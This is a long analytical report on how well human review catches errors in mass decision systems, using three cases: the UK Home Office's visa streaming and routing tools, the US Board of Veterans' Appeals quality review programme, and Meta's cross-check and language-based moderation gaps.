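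Inspectors also judged 71 of 256 refusal letters unsatisfactory. One letter said that a family visitor could not afford the trip, despite undisputed evidence of £24,000 in savings. In another, the officer assessed the applicant's circumstances in Turkey, although the application came from Tel Aviv. Some letters contained paragraphs that officers appeared to have copied from other people's cases.

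Managers carried out most of the required reviews, and Bolt thought that referring higher-risk cases to them was an effective safeguard against wrong decisions. But they recorded most reviews in a template and often missed obvious faults. In eight cases with particularly poor records, the manager had noted that they were satisfactory. One manager reviewed the same letter twice and left unsuitable wording in it. A more careful manager took the time to read the earlier applications and noticed that an officer had doubted whether a married couple had ever met, although the applicant had visited the spouse in Britain several times since 2011.

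The Croydon centre had five managers in post instead of the agreed eight, and 3,600 mismatches over two months works out at roughly 18 per manager per working day. The managers told inspectors that they had been unable to do any of the random checks that were supposed to supplement the required reviews. Those checks might have caught a wrongful Red refusal.

Comparing Croydon with Istanbul, which was much better staffed, gives some idea of whether thin review caused errors. In the samples they took on site, inspectors disputed 11 of 49 refusals at Croydon and 5 of 50 at Istanbul. In the earlier samples, however, they disputed six decisions at Croydon and eight at Istanbul. The centres also handled different countries, and Croydon relied more on temporary officers. The evidence is consistent with better review preventing errors, but it is too mixed to establish this.

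### The Home Office's reply

Bolt recommended that the Home Office change its review system to account for confirmation bias in Green approvals. The Home Office rejected this, saying that the rating did not determine an officer's decision and that every officer had to assess every application against the immigration rules. This answered a stronger claim than Bolt had made. Bolt had described only a risk that the tool would become a decision-making tool in practice.

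The Croydon figures partly support the Home Office, because officers approved nearly half of all Red applications. But when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating as a justification. The gap in refusal rates, 51% for Red against 4% for Green, does not settle whether the ratings influenced decisions, because an accurate tool would produce a gap even if officers never saw its ratings. A fair test would give similar officers the same files with and without the ratings, which Bolt's inspection did not do.

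The Home Office also said that in April 2017, after the inspection, it had introduced a new review system that included sampling from all three colours and a daily random check. This was the right remedy in principle, because random selection can include decisions on which the tool and the officer agree. The Home Office did not say in its reply how many decisions the daily check would cover. It did accept Bolt's recommendation to review its use of templates.

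### The alleged feedback loop

In June 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and law, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). The charity argued that using nationality was direct race discrimination, that the tool encouraged confirmation bias, and that it was irrational because it created a feedback loop (Monckton Chambers, 2020, *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*).

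The alleged loop began with the list of nationalities that received automatic Red ratings. UK Human Rights Blog explains that a nationality could get onto this list through a high number of "adverse events", which included refused applications as well as overstaying and unauthorised work. Officers refused Red applications more often, and those refusals counted as further adverse events, which helped keep the nationality on the list.

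Suppose two countries each send 1,000 applicants, and 2% of admitted visitors from either country break their visa conditions. The tool rates everyone from the first country Red and everyone from the second Green. At Croydon's refusal rates, officers refuse 514 people from the first country and 36 from the second. About 10 of the admitted visitors from the first country and 19 from the second break their conditions. Counting refusals and breaches together, the first country has about 524 adverse events and the second about 55, although admitted visitors from both countries break their conditions at the same rate.

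The example assumes that the ratings cause the whole gap in refusals, which was the point in dispute. The actual feedback loop may have been much weaker, and outsiders could not measure it because the Home Office had not disclosed how the tool weighted its factors. But the design was unsound even if the effect was small, because the list used refusals, which record officers' opinions of applicants, as evidence of how people of a given nationality behave.

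No court ruled on any of this. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would suspend the tool while it redesigned the process, and the suspension took effect on 7 August. In the letter, they denied that the tool was discriminatory. The BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* reports that the department also rejected Foxglove's description of the system as "speedy boarding for white people". UK Human Rights Blog says Foxglove cited Bolt's report as finding that the tool had come to be used for decision-making, which overstated Bolt's warning.

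### Personal attributes first, then nationality again

Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, describes what came next. At first, staff sorted visitor applications by hand using four questions about the applicant:

- Had they recently travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries?
- Would the trip cost them no more than a tenth of their annual income?
- Had they or their sponsor been in work for the past two years?
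- Did they plan to stay for less than a month?

Applicants who met at least three of these conditions were classed as "non-complex" and assigned to a junior officer. All others were classed as "complex" and assigned to a more senior one.

The Home Office resumed using nationality to sort visa applications in October 2021, under a new ministerial authorisation. The next month it partly automated the process and named it the Complexity Application Routing Solution. The system uses risk profiles that combine nationality with other characteristics, and applications that match a profile go to a senior officer. A nationality qualifies for the authorised list based on asylum claims or on refusals for reasons such as false documents.

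This should weaken the alleged loop, because ordinary refusals no longer count. Only applicants whom officers approved can claim asylum as visa holders, so refusing more applicants does not add to those claims. Refusals for deception are a less reliable measure, because they depend partly on how hard officers look for it. In one week at Croydon, staff found 80 to 100 forgeries among applications that the system had sent for extra checks.

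Some profiles were also broad. One covered everyone of a particular nationality who applied for a six-month visit at a particular centre. The Home Office justified it by saying that about 6% of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after receiving a visa, which means about 94% had not. Applicants routed as complex often waited longer, even if they eventually succeeded. Of the applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, the Home Office decided 92% of the non-complex ones within its 15-working-day target, but only 50% of the complex ones.

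### What the 2023 inspection found

Neal concluded that the new system appeared to comply with equality law and that officers were generally deciding applications on their merits. Inspectors read a random sample of 100 applications and judged that the system had routed 96 correctly. In 81 of the 100, they saw no sign that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that they took the routing into account, which staff explained as standard wording. One manager contrasted the new system with the old, under which "red was refuse and green was issue". This was one person's recollection, but it seems at odds with the Home Office's reply to Bolt.

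Local practice did not always follow the official design. One centre required officers to refer all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this. Elsewhere in the process, staff who entered applications into the system had daily targets of 50 or 70. One said they were not reading the information but "just looking for trigger words".

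Under the improved policy, managers had to review 10% of complex decisions and 10% of non-complex ones every day, whether or not the outcome was surprising. If they met this target and chose cases at random, a wrongful refusal in the complex group would have about a one in ten chance of being reviewed. Neal found that managers did not fully follow the policy and did fewer reviews when many new officers arrived, which is when errors are most likely.

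Sixteen of the 100 sampled applications had been reviewed, so reviews were not scarce in that day's files, but inspectors had concerns about the quality of two of them. In one, a manager had approved a refusal letter whose reasons did not match the rules it cited. The Home Office disputed part of that criticism but accepted that the letter should have cited another rule. Junior officers also said they rarely heard whether they had been right to refer a case to a senior colleague, so they had little chance to learn from those decisions.

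The Home Office (2023) accepted all five of Neal's recommendations and said it had issued a new framework in March for reviewing visitor decisions. It also made the routing system permanent.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

The Home Office has since begun using the tool for some student visas, and in April 2025 extended it to marriage and family visas and to relatives joining refugees. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of overstayers*, reports more than 200 risk profiles for visitors, compared with the 42 that the Home Office gave Neal's inspectors. Between January 2024 and June 2025 the tool routed 896,185 visitor applications as complex, or 21% of the total. The Home Office maintains that the tool does not make decisions. Tuckett agrees that it improves efficiency but points out that routing affects how much scrutiny applicants receive, and that keeping the profiles secret will inevitably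 make some people mistrust it.

Managers now have to review only a small share of experienced officers' decisions. On one day a month, they must check at least 25% of the non-complex decisions an officer makes that day, or 50% of the complex ones. An officer who decides 50 non-complex applications a day makes about 1,050 decisions a month, of which a manager must check 13, or about 1.2%. For complex applications, the minimum is about 2.4%. A separate team samples further decisions when it notices a trend. Managers also check every decision by a new officer and every "Super Priority" application, so visitors who can afford to pay extra for a faster decision are guaranteed a review.

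The Home Office still learns more from wrongful approvals than from wrongful refusals. When a visa holder claims asylum, a specialist team re-examines the original decision and tells the officer about any mistake. There is no comparable automatic check when an honest visitor is refused. On some visa routes, a refused applicant can pay £80 for an administrative review, in which another official looks for errors. These reviews overturned 4,229 refusals of people applying from abroad between January 2024 and June 2025. But the government now warns that a result can take 12 months or more, and by then the reason for a short trip has usually passed.

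Tuckett found that the Home Office's quality checks were still failing to prevent some serious errors in decisions and letters. The inspection was about overstaying, so the 100 files inspectors sampled all belonged to people who had received visas and later overstayed. To estimate how often the system wrongly turns people away, reviewers would need to judge a similar sample of refusals, drawn at random from both the complex and non-complex groups, without knowing how the system had routed them.

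## Random quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, a tribunal within the US Department of Veterans Affairs, hears appeals from veterans who disagree with the department about their benefits, usually disability compensation. The Board chose draft decisions for review at random, whereas British visa managers mainly reviewed decisions that departed from a rating. Random selection meant that no type of veteran was systematically left out, and it allowed researchers to test whether the review helped.

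A veteran who loses at the Board can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the department. The court seldom reverses the Board outright and far more often remands the case, which means sending it back for a new decision. A remand can add years to the veteran's wait.

### How the programme worked

The Board set up its quality review programme in 1998, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) describes how the programme worked between 2003 and 2016. The Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions, and a team of full-time staff attorneys checked them. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft before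 the Board issued it. The programme's stated goals were to measure accuracy and reduce remands.

The reviewers were well qualified. SIEPR calls them an elite group, and David Ames, one of the study's four authors, had been their chief. They also saw each draft while it could still be changed.

### What the natural experiment found

The Board chose drafts for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike on average in difficulty, in the judges who wrote them and in the veterans they concerned. Any later difference beyond chance would therefore be an effect of the review. If supervisors had chosen the drafts, they might have picked the hardest ones, and reviewed decisions could then have done worse in court than the others even if the review had improved them. Researchers call this kind of random selection a natural experiment, because the Board randomised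 the cases for its own purposes, not for a study.

Ho and colleagues used the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases to compare how often veterans appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions, and how often the court sent those decisions back. They found that review had no appreciable effect on either rate. Veterans appealed even the decisions in which reviewers had found no errors about as often as unreviewed ones.

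They describe their estimates as precise, and a rough calculation shows how precise a sample of this size could be. Suppose reviewers checked 5% of 600,000 decisions, or 30,000, and veterans appealed 8% of all decisions, which was the Board's figure in 2023. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' appeal rates is

√(0.08 × 0.92 × (1/30,000 + 1/570,000))

or about 0.16 percentage points. The 95% margin is therefore about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have detected a fall in the appeal rate from 8% to 7.5%. The margin for remands would be similar.

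But reviewers could directly improve only the drafts in which they found errors, and they found errors in only about 6%. If the court sends back 80% of appealed decisions, as it did in recent years, about 6.4% of all Board decisions end in a remand. If the flagged drafts were no more likely than others to be remanded, correcting all of them perfectly would have lowered that rate from 6.4% to 6.0%, a barely detectable change. If the reviewers had instead caught and fixed half of the problems that led to remands, the rate would have fallen by about three points, which the study would certainly have detected. The result is therefore strong evidence that the programme left most of those problems in place, but weaker evidence that a memorandum failed to improve the draft it concerned.

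The comparison also can't measure benefits that improved reviewed and unreviewed decisions alike. Judges may write more carefully if any draft might be checked, and the Board has used its reviewers' findings in training. The court's remand rate has stayed high, which gives little sign of such a general improvement, but the rate also depends on which cases veterans appeal and how the court treats them.

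### How the Board could report 94% accuracy

The Board reported an accuracy rate of 94% for 2018, meaning that the attorneys had recorded no error in 94% of the drafts reviewed. Ho and Marcus (2019) point out in *When the VA Misrepresents Performance, Veterans Suffer* that the Board's output rose 62% in the same year, from 52,661 decisions to 85,288.

The gap between the Board's 94% accuracy rate and the court's 80% remand rate arises partly because they cover different sets of decisions. The Board samples all its decisions, including those that gave veterans what they wanted, while the court reviews only those that veterans appealed. On the figures above, veterans would appeal 800 of every 10,000 decisions, and the court would send back 640. If the Board's reviewers checked all 10,000, they would find errors in about 600. That is close to the court's total, so the two rates do not contradict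 each other arithmetically.

The reviewers and the court often disagreed about which decisions were flawed. Ho and Marcus report that when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had judged free of error, the court reversed them or sent them back about three quarters of the time. When both examined the same decisions, the reviewers found defective reasoning at only one-sixth of the court's rate. This comparison is the strongest evidence against the accuracy figure because it doesn't depend on which decisions veterans chose to appeal.

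The reviewers applied a much more lenient standard than the court. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the rules. Reviewers had to respect judges' discretion and record only errors that the Board called "undebatable". They could send a judge feedback only if most of the review team and its chief agreed that the problem met the Board's definition of an error. The court also considers whether the Board has adequately explained its decision, and inadequate explanations made up about three quarters of the reasons for remand that Curda analysed. The adequacy of an explanation is often debatable, so a rule that excludes debatable errors will exclude many of these.

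The Board had a reason to limit what reviewers could challenge. A judge who must satisfy a team of agency attorneys on every point is less independent, and an agency could use such reviews to press for more denials. But the Board could have let reviewers comment on weak explanations while leaving the final decision to the judge.

Earlier criticism had pushed the Board to define error more narrowly. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) criticized the Board for understating its accuracy by counting formatting mistakes. By the time of GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005), the Board was counting only errors that could lead the court to reverse a decision or send it back. The change was sensible, but it makes the difference between the reviewers' findings and the court's harder to defend.

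### A target that rewarded finding fewer errors

The Board also had a reason to keep the lenient standard. It calculated its accuracy rate from drafts, so an error that reviewers found lowered the rate even if the judge then corrected the decision. Stricter review would have helped more veterans but made the Board look less accurate.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective "by design", because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. The records may show this conflict, but it is harder to establish that anyone meant the review to fail, since the incentive to meet the target could have produced the same result unintentionally.

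*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a longer article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2020, argues that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other outside overseers. The Board cited the accuracy rate in its annual reports and at congressional hearings. SIEPR reports that the department's general counsel questioned the accuracy figures in 2010 because remands were so common, and that about 100 of the Board's staff attorneys sent congressional committees a statement of lost confidence in 2017.

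Ames told SIEPR that talented attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been working to reduce errors. Ames knew the programme from the inside, but was criticising a former employer and had moved to a law firm. The random comparison does not depend on Ames's opinion of the Board.

The Board had two of the four parts of oversight depth, a fair sample and competent reviewers. But the reviewers worked for the agency they were scoring, and judges did not have to act on their findings. An AI developer could make the same mistake by checking an equal share of a chatbot's answers in every language while telling reviewers to record only blatant failures. Every language might then get a good score even though less blatant failures remained.

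### What the Government Accountability Office found

Curda found that judges could follow a memorandum, ask the reviewers to reconsider or leave the error uncorrected. The Board did not track which option they chose. Its officials said they were unsure whether tracking would be useful, since judges had the final say.

In the year to September 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the appeals system the department introduced in 2019 to carry out a 2017 law. The accuracy rate was 91.9%, against the Board's goal of 92%. Curda estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions under that system may have contained at least one error by the Board's definition. Judges may have corrected some of these before veterans received them, but the Board could not say how many.

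According to the Board's documents, the yearly accuracy rate had a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. That margin covers only chance differences in which drafts were sampled, not mistakes that reviewers overlooked or could not count under the rules. The Board could therefore measure its accuracy rate precisely and still greatly underestimate how many decisions were flawed.

A single official calculated the rates, and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original error data for 2019 and 2020, and the data it reconstructed from old memoranda and emails did not match the rates it had given GAO. It had not fully analysed why the court sent so many decisions back. Reducing these remands had been one of the programme's original goals, but officials told GAO that it was not a goal.

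### The Board's reply

The Board's vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, defended its record at a November 2023 hearing, published by the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs as *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024). Arnold said that the Board selected cases for review before anyone knew the outcome and applied a different standard from the court's. He added that more than 92% of the Board's decisions were never appealed, and that the rest were a select group in which it "just could not get to yes".

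Arnold also argued that most remands are weak evidence of whether the Board reached the right result. Lawyers for the veteran and the department agreed to send 78% of the appeals filed at the court back to the Board before any judge had seen them, much as parties settle a lawsuit. Usually the Board only had to explain its denial more fully. When the court's judges ruled on the merits, they upheld about 500 decisions a year and reversed one or two dozen. Arnold said relatively few veterans received more money after a remand, while their lawyers collected $45–50 million a year in fees.

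Zachary Stolz, a partner at the veterans' law firm Chisholm Chisholm & Kilpatrick, disputed this account in written testimony to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, pointing out that the comparison between decisions upheld and reversed leaves out remands ordered by judges. In 2022 judges upheld 411 decisions and at least partly set aside about 1,120, so they upheld about 27%. In the remands agreed between the parties, the department's lawyers had accepted that the Board erred in some way, such as by ignoring favourable evidence. Stolz's firm has an interest in defending these appeals, but the 27% comes from the court's published figures.

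The department's lawyer at the hearing, Mary Ann Flynn, partly supported both sides. Flynn said that agreed remands often involve "a lot of horse trading", but named inadequate medical examinations and poor explanations as the most common errors. A remand is therefore an imperfect sign of a bad decision. It would help to know how often a new decision changes the outcome, but the witnesses and committee members disagreed on that too. One congressman cited a figure of 69%, but Arnold objected that the analysis behind it included changes made up to three years later, when the evidence in a case might be quite different.

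Arnold's points explain much of the difference between the Board's headline figure and the court's. They explain less of the natural experiment's result, because reviewed and unreviewed decisions went to the same court and the same lawyers negotiated over them. If agreed remands are partly arbitrary, the review could have improved decisions in ways the remand rate didn't reflect. But the Board would then need other evidence of improvement, and its accuracy rate doesn't count, because that rate measured drafts before anyone had corrected them.

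### Changes since 2023

The Board has since fixed several weaknesses in its records. In December 2024 it adopted a written procedure for calculating the figure, which it now calls a "quality assurance rate" instead of an accuracy rate. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023, updated since the testimony), an official from the Board's budget office must certify the calculation. Judges have ten days to say whether they will correct each error reviewers report.

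Judges seem willing to act on reviewers' feedback. Board officials said that judges rejected only 0.35% of it between October 2023 and April 2024, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*. This suggests that the programme is now limited mainly by how few errors reviewers report, rather than by resistance from judges. But the figure is based on what judges said they would do, and checking the final decisions would provide better evidence.

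GAO has closed its recommendations on calculating the rate and tracking corrections, but two others remained open in March 2025. One was for the Board to investigate the causes of common errors and remands. The Board has hired a consultant for this work and now sends judges monthly reports on their decisions that the court has returned. The other was to study how consistently its judges decide cases, which the Board rejects because it believes pressure for consistency could threaten their independence.

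The court still returns about 80% of the Board decisions it reviews, according to *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, an analysis by Stolz's firm, CCK Law. A bill introduced in December 2025 would require the Board to identify the causes of remands and delays in its annual report. Congress Docket's *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the bill cleared the House committee in May 2026.

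## Meta's content moderation: extra review for some accounts and thin cover for some languages

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reviews some users' posts far more than others' before removing them. It guarantees an extra check only to accounts on its lists, whereas the Board of Veterans' Appeals picked drafts for an extra check at random. For everyone else, the quality of moderation depends partly on language, because Meta has had better software and better-matched reviewers for some languages than for others.

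### How Meta moderates a post

Moderation usually starts with a report from a user or with a classifier, a program that estimates whether a post breaks the rules. The software may act by itself or send the post to a human reviewer. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), Meta decides which posts get human review partly by how serious the threat might be and how many people are likely to see the post. Meta would not say how many reports human moderators never read.

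If the software or the reviewer finds a violation, Meta removes the post or covers it with a warning screen. It may also record a strike against the account, and repeated strikes lead to restrictions or a ban. The user can usually appeal, and a successful appeal cancels the strike. A user who loses can then appeal to the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta created and funds, but the Board takes very few cases.

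Over-enforcement (acting against permitted content) and under-enforcement (failing to act against prohibited content) are both unavoidable at Meta's scale. According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (2022), Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Even with 99% accuracy, it would make about a million mistakes a day.

### Who was on the cross-check lists

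Cross-check is Meta's system for giving some posts further human review before acting against them. It drew public attention in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice, and the Board published its opinion in December 2022.

Meta's lists covered six kinds of account:

- governments and other civic figures
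- people involved in major world events
- media organisations, businesses and creators, including advertisers
- accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake
- accounts that posed a legal risk to the company
- accounts whose content was already under review

Meta emphasised journalists in war zones and community leaders when it described the programme, but it had no comprehensive way of deciding which journalists or human rights defenders in a given country belonged on the lists. By contrast, a dedicated team made sure that eligible government officials were included. A business could qualify by spending or generating enough money on Meta's apps. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake.

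The Board could not check the balance between these groups. Meta declined to hand over the lists, citing privacy law, and almost five months after the first request it supplied only limited data without names. In that data, 20% of the listed accounts were in the United States or Canada, and 42% of the content reviewed through the lists came from there. The two countries had only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. Relative to their number of Facebook users, they therefore got about seven times as many of these reviews as the rest of the world. The comparison is rough because the reviews also covered Instagram.

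Meta's revenue per user was about twelve times higher in those countries than in Asia-Pacific, and the Board thought financial incentives had shaped the programme. But the lists don't explain the whole gap. Each listed account in the two countries generated nearly three times as many reviews as one elsewhere, perhaps because it posted more or because Meta's software detected more possible violations in English.

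### Up to five reviews before removal

A post from a listed account could go through five stages:

1. Software or a human reviewer decided that the post broke the rules.
2. A regional team with knowledge of the language and country looked at it again.
3. A specialist group, the Early Response Team, reviewed it and could authorise removal.
4. That team could consult policy, legal and communications staff.
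5. Senior executives could make the final decision.

If anyone from the second stage onwards found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up. As with the British visa tool, only one kind of decision led to another check.

Requiring more reviewers to agree before Meta removes a post reduces over-enforcement but increases under-enforcement. Suppose two further reviewers must agree, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. If the first check wrongly flagged a permitted post, there is a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that both reviewers repeat the mistake and Meta removes it. If the post does break the rules, there is a 19% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) that at least one reviewer wrongly clears it and it stays up. With four further reviewers, the chances are 0.01% and about 34%.

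The reviewers' mistakes were not independent because the Early Response Team lacked language and regional expertise and relied on the regional team's translations and explanations. A mistranslation could mislead both teams.

The Early Response Team could also apply exceptions that ordinary reviewers could not, such as one for newsworthy posts. Listed accounts were guaranteed access to reviewers with these powers, but only about 0.01% of the content Meta had identified for enforcement reached them through cross-check. Meta maintained that the same policies applied to everyone. The Board called this misleading because so few posts reached a reviewer who could apply all of those policies.

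### How long prohibited posts stayed up

While a listed account's post waited for review, other users could still see and share it. Meta told the Board that a final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta said it had classed the posts with the longest waits as less severe.

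A case involving the Brazilian footballer Neymar casts doubt on how well that ranking worked. The Board cites a *Guardian* report that Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that people viewed them 56 million times before Meta removed them more than a day later. Meta blamed a backlog for the delay. It told the Board that it would normally have disabled an account for this, but that it had only removed the content.

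Meta also automatically exempted some accounts from particular rules, a practice it called "technical corrections". It applied about a thousand of these exemptions a day, mainly for spam and impersonation, where it considered a real violation unlikely. Meta acknowledged that poor control of the exemptions had previously left some accounts free from many kinds of enforcement.

### What ordinary users got

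In 2021 Meta began choosing some posts for extra review based on their content, and by early 2022 every user's posts were eligible. A program ranked posts by how sensitive the topic was, how many people might see the post and how likely the first decision was to be wrong. The sensitivity of the account was still a factor.

This design was fairer, but the regional teams had to deal with listed accounts first. If nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. Reviewers cleared 70–80% of the ordinary users' posts they did reach.

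For example, if the program selected 1,000 posts and reviewers reached 600, they would clear about 420 at the lower rate. If the other 400 were similar, Meta would remove about 280 posts that a reviewer would have cleared. The real number could be smaller, because reviewers may have reached the most doubtful decisions first. The Board still thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing a significant number of posts because it had too few reviewers.

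For listed accounts, the share of posts cleared on review varied between 30% and 90% over the year. Meta used this "overturn rate" to judge whether cross-check was working, but an overturn shows only that two reviewers disagreed, not which one was right. The Board saw no evidence that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. A blind re-check of random samples could have tested this.

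### Meta's case for protecting prominent accounts

Meta argued that mistakes on prominent accounts do more harm. Removing a health agency's post by mistake could keep information from many people in an emergency, and removing an advertiser's could damage its business and Meta's reputation. Meta also said it preferred to leave up too much from these accounts because of "the perception of censorship". It makes some sense to focus limited attention where errors do the most harm, as with the triage of appeals in the American courts.

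But a large audience also makes a prohibited post more harmful, and Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views while they are new. A delay of several days therefore leaves the post up when it can do the most damage. Audience size also doesn't justify selecting accounts for their advertising spending or their access to executives. The Board accepted that some extra review was useful, but concluded that Meta had designed the lists more to serve business concerns than to protect vulnerable speakers.

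### What Meta accepted and how the programme has changed

In a March 2023 update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta accepted 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, declined five, and agreed to study one. In its detailed reply to the Board, Meta promised to clear the backlog, use reviewers who know the relevant language and region wherever possible, and separate business accounts from those listed for human rights reasons where it can. Meta said it already removed some extremely severe content while review continued.

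Meta refused to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets. It also refused to let users apply to be listed, and declined to report how many views prohibited posts gained while awaiting review. Without that figure, outsiders can't weigh the harm from delays against the benefit of preventing wrongful removals.

Meta still runs the programme. It renamed the list-based part Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024, and in its report for the second half of that year it ruled out publishing how many accounts it adds to it. According to Meta's next half-yearly report, the cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend the programme to more users. Meta then invested further in a separate system that gives some posts several reviews, depending on factors such as views and potential for harm. This could extend the extra review to more users, but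 Meta has not shown how much it has narrowed the gap between listed accounts and everyone else.

Meta still makes mistakes in moderating prominent accounts. In October 2026 the Oversight Board criticised a series of moderation failures involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026).

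### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Language can affect moderation even when no list favors one group over another. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to wider violence, including Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli air strikes on Gaza. Palestinian users complained that Meta was removing their posts, and the Oversight Board later called for an independent examination of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta hired the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to conduct it.

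BSR reviewed internal data and individual cases, interviewed Meta staff and affected users, and published its findings in September 2022. It found both over-enforcement and under-enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew, but Arabic had more over-enforcement per user, while Hebrew appeared to have more under-enforcement. Meta's systems also detected possible violations before anyone reported them at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew.

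One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Cases then rose to as much as ten times the usual number on the busiest days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

If Meta has a classifier for one language but not for another, it can wrongly remove more posts in the first and miss more prohibited posts in the second. Suppose users write 100,000 posts in each language, of which 1,000 break the rules. In the first language, the classifier finds 800 of these but also flags 1% of the permitted posts, or 990. In the second, Meta relies on user reports, and users report 200 posts, all of them prohibited. If Meta removes every flagged or reported post, it wrongly removes 990 posts and misses 200 prohibited ones in the first language. In the second, it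 wrongly removes none but misses 800.

A reviewer who understood the posts could save most of the 990. BSR suspected that Arabic speakers often lacked such a reviewer, because Meta may not have sent their posts to people who knew the dialect. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so its reviewers were likely to understand both the words and the context. Meta may therefore have run more automated checks for violations on Arabic posts than on Hebrew ones, but reviewed the resulting decisions less competently.

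BSR also thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. That dialect is less common, and the classifier was trained on reviewers' past decisions. If those reviewers had misunderstood Palestinian posts, the classifier would repeat their mistakes.

### Other causes of the gap

Some of the difference came from Meta's rules. American law restricts support for groups the US government has designated as terrorist organisations, and Meta's own policy also banned praise of them. Hamas, which governed Gaza, is one of these groups, so Palestinians, unlike Israelis, could break the policy by praising a governing authority. Penalties under this policy were especially severe. Better reviewers would have made fewer mistakes but would still have had to enforce the policy.

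Other errors came from poor internal controls. A contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a list of blocked terms. This hid the hashtag from search results, although many people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. Meta has since required its own expert teams to approve such additions.

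BSR found unintentional bias but no sign that Meta had intended to favour either side. Its evidence for the size of that bias is limited. BSR could not say how much enforcement there should have been, because nobody knew what share of Arabic or Hebrew posts broke the rules. Meta had no specific measure of under-enforcement, and BSR considered the internal data unsuitable for detailed publication. BSR described the routing of dialects as a possible cause that Meta should investigate.

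### What Meta fixed, and what happened next

Meta launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech in 2022, and Meta (2023) marked the recommendation for that classifier complete. The same report said that two years of data supported routing posts by Arabic dialect, but that this would require a fundamental change to Meta's systems. Meta had not finished the routing when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and war began in Gaza. Meta (2024) reported that it had since improved the routing of Arabic posts and added moderation resources for Hebrew.

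Meta had a classifier for Hebrew, but The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* reported in August 2024 that the company lacked the process for measuring accuracy in Hebrew that it used for Arabic. Meta replied that it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The same summary describes internal rules that banned calls to boycott Jewish or Muslim shops but permitted calls to boycott Arab ones, so a reviewer could apply the rules correctly and still treat the groups differently.

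In October 2024, twelve organisations complained in a joint letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine and failed to adequately moderate hostile speech in Hebrew. In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, Meta launched the main fix that BSR had proposed for Arabic, a system that identifies a post's dialect and prioritises sending it to moderators likely to understand it.

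Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the launch. Those rates could help show whether poor routing had caused the over-enforcement. Dialect speakers could re-examine random samples of decisions from both periods. If they found fewer wrongful removals after the change, mainly in the dialects that Meta had previously misrouted, routing would be a likely cause. A fall in wrongful removals across every dialect could instead come from Meta's relaxation of its rules in 2024.

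In the same update, its last on the review, Meta counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. It had agreed to some of these only in part, such as adding capacity for urgent reports from outside organisations. It dropped a proposal to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, because of limited resources and other priorities. Meta will keep measuring hate speech overall, but not by targeted group.

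### Languages with little cover

Leaked company documents from the same year as the crisis describe similar problems elsewhere. Facebook never flagged some anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group in India because it lacked reviewers and software that could handle Hindi and Bengali, according to an Associated Press story in the Jersey Evening Post. Both languages have hundreds of millions of speakers, so widespread use of a language does not guarantee good moderation. Facebook replied that it had spent two years recruiting more people who knew local dialects and topics.

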